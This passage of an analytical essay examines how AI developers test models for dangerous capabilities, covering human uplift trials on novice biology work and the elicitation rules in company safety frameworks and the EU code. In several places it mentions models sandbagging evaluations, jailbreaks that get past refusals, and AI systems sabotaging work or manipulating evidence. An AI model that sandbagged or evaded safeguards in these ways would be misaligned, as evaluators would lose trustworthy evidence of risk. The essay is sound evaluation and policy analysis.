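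Shih and colleagues also built a case in which an edit did change the information the model was using. They trained a model to track a changing state and write it down after each move. When they edited the model's internal record of one state, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on the other. Edits of the same kind in random directions had this effect in about 2% of cases. The right answer depended on both the edited state and the next move, so the edit could not have worked by pushing the model towards a fixed output.

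The same test is hard to apply to dangerous tasks because few of them have such a clear rule. A more practical control is to give the same help to a model known to lack the ability, such as a smaller one with similar training. If its score rises just as much, the help probably supplied the answers. The three benign models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* served a similar purpose, and an evaluator who accuses a commercial model of sandbagging would need something like them.

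## Trials with people: what it takes to claim uplift

Evaluators can safely overestimate a model when arguing that it can't do something, but not when claiming that it gives attackers uplift. Uplift is how much more people can achieve with a model than with the other resources available to them. To measure it, researchers compare two groups of people who differ only in whether they have the model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the model should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative, which in practice is the internet.

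### Crediting the model with someone else's work

Suppose that 10% of novices finish a task with only the internet, and 15% finish it if they also have a model. With an expert's help, 40% of the first group and 45% of the second would finish. If evaluators provide the expert only to the people with the model, they will compare 45% with 10% and measure a gain of 35 percentage points, of which the model contributed five. They make the same mistake if a novice gets ten drafts from a model and a grader with an answer key points out the correct one, because part of the success is due to the grader. A claim of uplift therefore has to rest on methods a real user could apply.

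Anthropic faced this problem when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Most of the specialists who worked with the model produced attack plans that they thought had only narrow gaps. Ten biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence had up to 16 hours with the same model, and none produced a plan that graders considered both likely to succeed and heavily dependent on the model's help. Anthropic reasoned that experts can find credible routes without the model, so it relied mainly on their ratings of how much the model had added. The median expert thought it saved meaningful time, and none gave it the top rating, which was for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. These ratings are opinions, and measuring the model's contribution would have required a group of similar experts working without it.

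Giving both groups the same help avoids this mistake but can hide real uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with models did better on seven. On the eighth, both groups received the key scientific paper, and the average scores were 0.53 with models and 0.58 without. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the need for a literature search, where the models might have helped. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task, so the result is weak evidence. Still, if real attackers would have to find the paper themselves, a trial that gives it to everyone may underestimate uplift.

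### 153 novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers registered the trial in advance, and those assessing the results did not know which participants had used models.

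The model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests and answers) switched off. Ordinary users can't switch these filters off, so in this respect the group had more access than it would in normal use. If the trial had found large uplift, anyone applying that result to the released products would also have had to show that attackers could get past the filters.

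Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using language models, which gave general advice on prompting and no examples from the study. Their laboratory training covered only safety. Nobody taught them to use the equipment or told them which materials they needed.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. People with models also tended to get further before they failed. They had a higher completion rate than the other group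 on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. Models from mid-2025 therefore probably helped these novices a little, but the trial did not establish this.

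### Larger effects on paper

Trials that ask people to write something, or to solve problems on a computer, have found larger effects.

| Trial | Participants | Result with a model | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: biology tasks on a computer, up to 13 hours | 57 novices | Over 17% accuracy | About 5% accuracy |
| Anthropic: plan for acquiring a bioweapon, up to two days | Groups of 8 to 10 | 63% of the marks with Claude Opus 4; 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% of the marks |
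| Anthropic: written laboratory protocol, 16 hours | PhD-level biologists: 12 with Mythos Preview, 10 with Claude Opus 4.6, 6 with neither | 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview; 6.6 with Opus 4.6 | Significantly worse than with Mythos Preview |

In the bioweapon planning trial, participants used versions of Claude without safeguards. They could use any software but got no hints about which tools to use or how. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte graded their plans. This design meets the deployable standard for anyone who can get past the safeguards. In this trial, Opus 4 raised the average score by a factor of 2.53, just below Anthropic's limit of 2.8. Anthropic thought a factor of five or more would add significant risk.

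The factor of 2.53 is imprecise because the trial had so few participants. Anthropic reports a spread of ±13 percentage points for both the Opus 4 and control groups. If those figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. The trial could not show whether the true factor was above or below 2.8, which supports Anthropic's decision to add safeguards anyway. It also did not show that anyone could carry out an attack, because every participant's plan contained critical failures.

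Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5. Unlike the other trials, this one left the models' safeguards in place, and 89.6% of the participants who used models wrote nothing to indicate difficulty getting past them, though some of them may have had trouble and not mentioned it.

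The novices would often have done better by copying a model's answers. On one molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 0.49, while novices with access to models averaged 0.25. Novices could use this method in practice, although they might not know in advance which model to copy. The measured uplift is therefore not an upper limit on how much these models could have helped. Similarly, in Anthropic's protocol trial, the protocols that Mythos Preview wrote alone with additional tools averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than those written by biologists who used the model.

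Trials with people are still rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with running one.

### What a null result leaves open

The laboratory trial does not rule out that the models of mid-2025 could help novices make a virus, partly because it had low statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The 95% interval for the core sequence also extends to a ratio of 2.62. At that ratio, models would raise the success rate to about 17%, or roughly ten more successes per hundred novices.

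A trial can be just as uninformative when nearly everyone succeeds. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no uplift, but the tasks were basic and the participants without a model also did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to improve results. To detect uplift, researchers need tasks that some people can complete without the model and many can't, and such tasks are hard to identify before running the trial.

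The novices may also have used the models badly. Some hardly used them, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would not necessarily have helped. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use, and a novice may not notice such errors.

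Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, points out in a post for METR (2026) that a trial like this measures a combination of what the model can do and how well participants can use it. Real users may learn to use it better, and other developers may build tools that make it easier to use. He considers the result informative, and it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk, but he doesn't think such trials can be the only basis for assessing that risk. Hong and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, which OpenAI tried to measure by fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm.

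Null results also go out of date. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. A 2023 experiment cited by Anthropic found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without language models. Two years later, Anthropic's own planning trial, which had a similar design, found a large difference with Opus 4. The two studies differed in more than the model, but a developer who had treated the first as lasting proof that models could not help would have been misled.

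These limits matter more as developers run out of automated tests that their models fail. MCNAIR's independent assessment of Anthropic's evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 found that most of the company's case for ruling out help with novel weapons depends on the model's failures in exercises with experts and non-experts. Such a failure shows that particular people did not get what they needed from the model in the time they had. To support a claim that the model cannot provide that help, evaluators would have to add the assistance they must leave out when claiming uplift. For example, they could give a third group both the model and a coach skilled at getting useful answers from it. If that group also failed, it would be harder to blame poor use of the model.

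### When success depends on an expert

If the coached group succeeded and the ordinary users did not, the evaluators would not have shown uplift for ordinary users. Developers would still have a good case for taking precautions, because an expert's prompts can spread as a template that anyone can copy, and a later version of the software may perform the checks the expert did by hand. A developer that waits for a trial to show that novices can succeed alone could lack safeguards when it needs them.

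The METR post similarly argues that because safeguards can take months to build, a developer has to decide when to start work on them as well as when they must be reliable. Righetti thinks developers should build and test safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. He proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests used for each release are still a good guide. Like any plan that relies on retesting, this one doesn't work for a model whose weights are public.

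Precautions such as filters block legitimate scientists as well as attackers. With enough expert help, almost any model can take part in a success, so a rule that treated every assisted success as proof of danger would soon cover models that add nothing. As with hints, the more the expert supplied, the less strongly a developer should react. But even if the expert spent days correcting the model's scientific judgement, the success is a reason to start preparing safeguards and to run a proper trial.

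An assisted success shows that this combination of person, model and help can complete the task, but not that the model was necessary or that a novice could replace the expert. It is also weak evidence of how much more likely an attack has become. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected a human-caused outbreak to be only about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift.

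If the threat is a skilled team, expertise doesn't count as extra help, and a trial should compare skilled people who have the model with equally skilled people who don't. Anthropic's protocol trial made this comparison with PhD-level biologists, but on written work rather than lab work. Righetti wants researchers to begin piloting larger studies of expert uplift now, although experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the task is to produce something new.

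## What the written rules require

By 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks, which describe which model abilities would require stronger safeguards and how the company will look for those abilities. Some also specify how hard testers must try to bring them out. The European Union has added a code of practice for the most advanced models.

A rule can require testers to match a realistic attacker's methods, skill and money, or to exceed them by adding help that no attacker could get. Suppose the pass mark on a dangerous task is 50%, and a model scores 35% with attacker-level methods and 60% when an expert corrects its mistakes. Under a matching rule, the developer can use the 35% to argue that the model can't do the task, but an exceeding rule rules out that argument because the model passed with the expert's help. If the model had scored only 35% with that help, the developer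 could have made the argument under either rule, provided the dominance condition held.

### Anthropic's realistic attackers

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect in May 2025. To keep a model under its existing safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold. This included showing that its researchers had tried and failed to get sufficiently useful results from the model "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers".

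Anthropic had to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model (get past its refusals with specially written prompts) or steal its weights. It therefore promised to test versions of the model without the safety training that could hide an ability. It also had to consider what an attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. At a minimum, it would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. This minimum does not include fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

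The word "extrapolate" lets Anthropic's researchers make a smaller effort than an attacker would and estimate what a larger one would achieve. This is reasonable if performance rises smoothly with effort, but risky if one new piece of software can multiply a score, as Project Naptime did. The policy has no rule for making the estimate.

Anthropic could add help beyond an attacker's means, but it did not have to. Version 2.2 gets its caution from other requirements.

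One requirement is a safety margin for later improvements. Anthropic had to show that a model would stay below the threshold unless "widely accessible" techniques improved surprisingly. It defined these as techniques available to a moderately resourced group, without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. The margin also covered the possibility that someone would modify the model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service, or steal it, in the months after testing.

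This definition suits the level 3 weapons threshold. It is less suitable for level 4, because a state programme may well have confidential information and build its own infrastructure. Anthropic still had to consider realistic state attackers in its tests, but it designed its allowance for future methods with a weaker group in mind.

The gap matters because Anthropic's level 3 security standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic left them out because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. To support this inability argument, Anthropic would have to test what a state could do with stolen weights, including by retraining the model.

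For AI research, Anthropic allowed itself to use an easier test as a conservative stand-in. If a model could not complete a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks, Anthropic would conclude that the model had reached neither research threshold. This test makes the task easier without giving the model any help.

Version 2.2 also required strong evidence that a model was below a threshold. If Anthropic could not show this, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", so doubt alone was enough to require stronger safeguards. In a footnote, Anthropic said it expected a long period in which nobody could demonstrate that models were close to a threshold, but it could not rule this out either. Anthropic followed this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards.

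### From fixed numbers to general promises

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic's methods included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between the tested model and a dangerous one. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. It also promised to estimate informally how much further training and research would improve the results.

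Anthropic explained that specific methods can go out of date and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Both reasons are fair, and the 1% figure was also weak because it depended on the developer's computing budget, which has no fixed relation to what an attacker can spend. For a large model, 1% could be more than most criminals can afford and less than a state would spend. But an outsider can check a number more easily than a promise to match an adversary whose methods are unknown.

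Anthropic had also failed to meet some of its own requirements. In a review published with the October 2024 update and still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations lacked basic techniques. Testers had not always asked the model to reason step by step, or sampled several answers and kept the best. Any user can ask for step-by-step reasoning, so tests without it could miss what even an attacker with modest skills could get from the model. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer.

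Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an employee who worked on stress-testing its safety measures acknowledged that there had been significant under-elicitation. But the employee said the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across.

That defence works only while the model is far from the threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic was writing that it had become increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had reached its first AI research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. When a model is that close, small shortcomings in elicitation can change the decision.

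### What version 3 left out

Anthropic rewrote its whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect that July, no longer includes the elicitation requirement. The word "elicitation" appears only in the changelog, in descriptions of earlier versions.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evaluation results, other evidence and reasoning about the level of risk. It promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, but does not define that effort. It says it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

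The table compares the two versions.

| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose resources set the level of effort? | The attacker's: "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers" | No stated actor; Anthropic promises "significant effort" |
| Must testers remove safeguards? | Yes, if they could hide an ability: "models without safety mechanisms" | No stated requirement |
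| Does Anthropic require or allow help beyond the attacker's means? | Allows it but does not require it; testers consider resources "a realistic attacker would have access to" | Allows it but does not require it; the choice of "capability evaluations" is open |
| Does the same standard apply to ruling a threat out and declaring it present? | No; without proof of inability, Anthropic will "act as though" the model has crossed the threshold | No stated standard for either; Anthropic reports "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds" |

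Version 3.4 still describes the attacker, but as part of a threshold. For novel chemical and biological weapons, it describes a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top universities. This is more specific than "realistic attackers", and testers could use it to work out a suitable level of effort, but Anthropic no longer promises to match such a team in its tests.

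Developers can also still make inability arguments. One of the policy's thresholds covers models that could sabotage important work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. When this risk first becomes plausible, Anthropic thinks a developer's case may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions and evidence about how models tend to behave. For models that automate research, it recommends that developers also consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

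Outside reviewers could object if Anthropic's tests were too weak, because their job includes assessing the rigour of its reasoning. However, Anthropic only has to commission a full review if a report both covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important safety information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. The policy also gives reviewers no elicitation standard for judging the tests.

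Since the change to Anthropic's main policy, a reader can no longer say that a particular test fell short of a promise in it. Anthropic may still have a written standard elsewhere, because it handles some legal requirements in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework that it published in December 2025. The change also doesn't mean that Anthropic's testers now make less effort.

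### OpenAI treats one test as a lower bound

OpenAI handled Astra according to the High and Critical levels in its *Preparedness Framework*. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. If a test doesn't bring out an ability, that can therefore affect how OpenAI builds a model as well as how it releases one.

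AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that, in the second version, OpenAI admits that "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. To argue that a model can't do something, OpenAI therefore needs more than a failed test, such as a margin for better elicitation methods or a reason to think that its team did at least as well as attackers would.

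OpenAI plans to run frequent "Scalable Evaluations," which need few resources, and less frequent but more rigorous "Deep Dives." Frequent tests can show that a score is rising, but they could all miss the same ability if they use the same limited software. The Deep Dives therefore have to check whether the Scalable Evaluations are still a good guide to what the model can do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can ask for further evaluation, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

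OpenAI lists sandbagging as a Research Category, a label for abilities that might lead to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. It is still developing threat models and elicitation techniques for these abilities. This classification reasonably reflects the science, since methods that recover abilities from password-locked models have not yet been proven on a model that began sandbagging by itself. But it leaves a gap in any argument that a model lacks an ability if that argument assumes the model tried its best.

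In separate guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI writes that "capability claims are only as strong as the elicitation behind them". It advises them to choose the software that best suits the task and the ability they want to measure. It cites GPT-5.5, whose measured performance on OpenAI's cyber ranges changed materially depending on the software used.

The same guidance has a stricter standard for testing safeguards, under which evaluators should try to produce "the strongest credible attack under the relevant adversary model". This means the best attack the assumed adversary could make, rather than a typical one. The attack should still match what that adversary has available, so one that depended on an evaluator's private answer key would not be credible for an adversary without one.

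### How the frameworks compare

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, most of which came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. To score well on the elicitation criterion, a company had to justify that its methods were "comprehensive enough to match the elicitation efforts of potential threat actors".

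| Score | Companies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | OpenAI | Describes several elicitation strategies with "nuance and expertise" |
| 75% | Anthropic, Microsoft | Recognise the need to match realistic attackers and list some methods, but give no quantitative details |
| 50% | G42, Google DeepMind, Meta | Give a moderate amount of information, with important gaps |
| 25% | Amazon | Gives limited information |
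| 0% | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI | Show no awareness that elicitation should match threat actors |

The reasons given for the 50% and 25% scores are the study's general definitions of those grades. The median score on this criterion is 37.5%, about twice the frameworks' overall median of 18%, so companies have written more about elicitation than about most other parts of risk management, though five scored zero on this criterion.

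A framework that matches attackers' abilities today can become outdated if attackers improve. Stelling and colleagues also graded companies on whether they account for improvements made to a model after its original training, such as better scaffolding. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with 50% each. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 25%.

Another criterion was whether companies monitor changes in the outside world, such as falling elicitation costs or more capable attackers. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind got 50% because it considers information beyond the model, including its own progress in speeding up machine-learning research. Meta got 25% for recognising that money may become less of a barrier to misuse. Without this kind of monitoring, a company could keep basing its tests on outdated assumptions about attackers.

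The frameworks also differ in how they define what counts as dangerous. Google DeepMind links its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define the phrase. Even if its testers matched an attacker perfectly, they would still have to decide for themselves which results were serious enough. Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Before Meta has to stop, someone must bring out a dangerous ability and also show that attackers could not get the same help elsewhere, which is something close to an uplift claim.

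xAI has little to say on either side. It scored zero on elicitation, and it promises only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". Its draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which it removed from the final version.

Outsiders would struggle to check whether any company's tests match real attackers. No company scored above 25% for having third parties vet its test protocols. Anthropic scored highest, at 50%, for letting third parties repeat its evaluations.

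Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote. They did not assess whether the procedures were well designed or whether the companies followed them, so OpenAI's 90% is not evidence that the simple agent software it used for gpt-oss was as good as an attacker's. Stelling and colleagues belong to SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, and they disclose that SaferAI contributed to G42's framework.

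Anthropic's 75% is for version 2.2 of its policy, because version 3 came out after the assessment ended. On the study's scale, a framework gets zero for a subject it doesn't mention. If Stelling and colleagues graded version 3.4 by itself, it would probably lose most or all of those marks.

The criterion requires only that the help a company gives a model match what an attacker would have. A company could get full marks without ever giving a model help that an attacker lacked, so a perfect score would not mean that its tests were conservative.

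### Europe's margin comes after the test

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, the EU's term for the most serious dangers from the most advanced models. The Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the AI Act. The EU's AI Office can use the code to assess the compliance of companies that choose to rely on it.

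The code's safety chapter ties elicitation to the realistic capabilities of the people who might misuse the model, which is close to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. But a company that signs the code can't rewrite it, whereas Anthropic can remove a requirement from its own policy, as it did in 2026.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must decide whether the risks are acceptable before they go ahead with development or deployment. They do this by comparing the risks with defined tiers that include safety margins. Companies therefore apply the safety margin after the test, when they interpret the result.

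A margin and extra help protect against different mistakes. Suppose a model scores 35% in an attacker-level test with a pass mark of 50%. If the rule requires a ten-point margin, the developer can go ahead, because 35% is below 40%. Any missed method that adds less than 15 points would still leave the model below the pass mark, even if nobody identifies the method, but one that adds 20 points would take it past. A test with expert corrections might show that the model failed only because of one fixable mistake, though it could also miss a method unrelated to those corrections. A developer that has the resources for both should use both.

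The code also commits signatories to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including after release. Unless the weights are public, this makes it easier to use a modest margin, since the company can test again when better methods appear.

### Should a rule demand more than the attacker has?

None of these provisions requires a developer to give the model help that the attacker could not get. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the European code refer to realistic attackers, and OpenAI's guidance on safeguards refers to the strongest credible attack. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer went further, but it was meant as a margin for larger models.

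One of Anthropic's plans for models that can automate AI research comes closest to an exceeding standard. In version 3.4, Anthropic aims to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants combined in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. The plan covers safeguards, not tests of what the model can do, but it shows that a company can define "better than outsiders" in measurable terms. A similar comparison could test the dominance condition. Outside teams would try to bring out an ability with realistic resources, and the developer would check whether its own assisted tests always did at least as well.

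Using the attacker as a reference point makes sense for two reasons. A rule that treated every assisted success as proof of danger would restrict models for abilities that came from the expert helping them. A fixed list of required help would also go out of date, as Anthropic found with its more modest requirements.

The main weakness of trying to match attackers' strength is that nobody knows exactly what attackers can do. If a team is as likely to overestimate that strength as to underestimate it, about half of its tests will be weaker than the attacks they stand in for. A claim that a model cannot do something needs a conservative bound, so testers should aim above their best estimate of the attackers' strength.

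A rule could allow for this by treating the two claims differently. It could require testers to match a strong attacker in every case, and to add further help when they want to rule out a danger. If the model succeeded only with the extra help, the developer would have to either investigate what the help contributed or apply the safeguards anyway.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already required Anthropic to prove that a model lacked a capability, and allowed it to give the model extra help in testing. A rule that made such help compulsory would also need to make developers disclose it. In its guidance, OpenAI asks evaluators to report their elicitation strategy, software and budget. With that information and a list of any hints, corrections or answer keys, a reader could judge whether the help given in a failed test matched, exceeded or fell short of what an attacker could provide.
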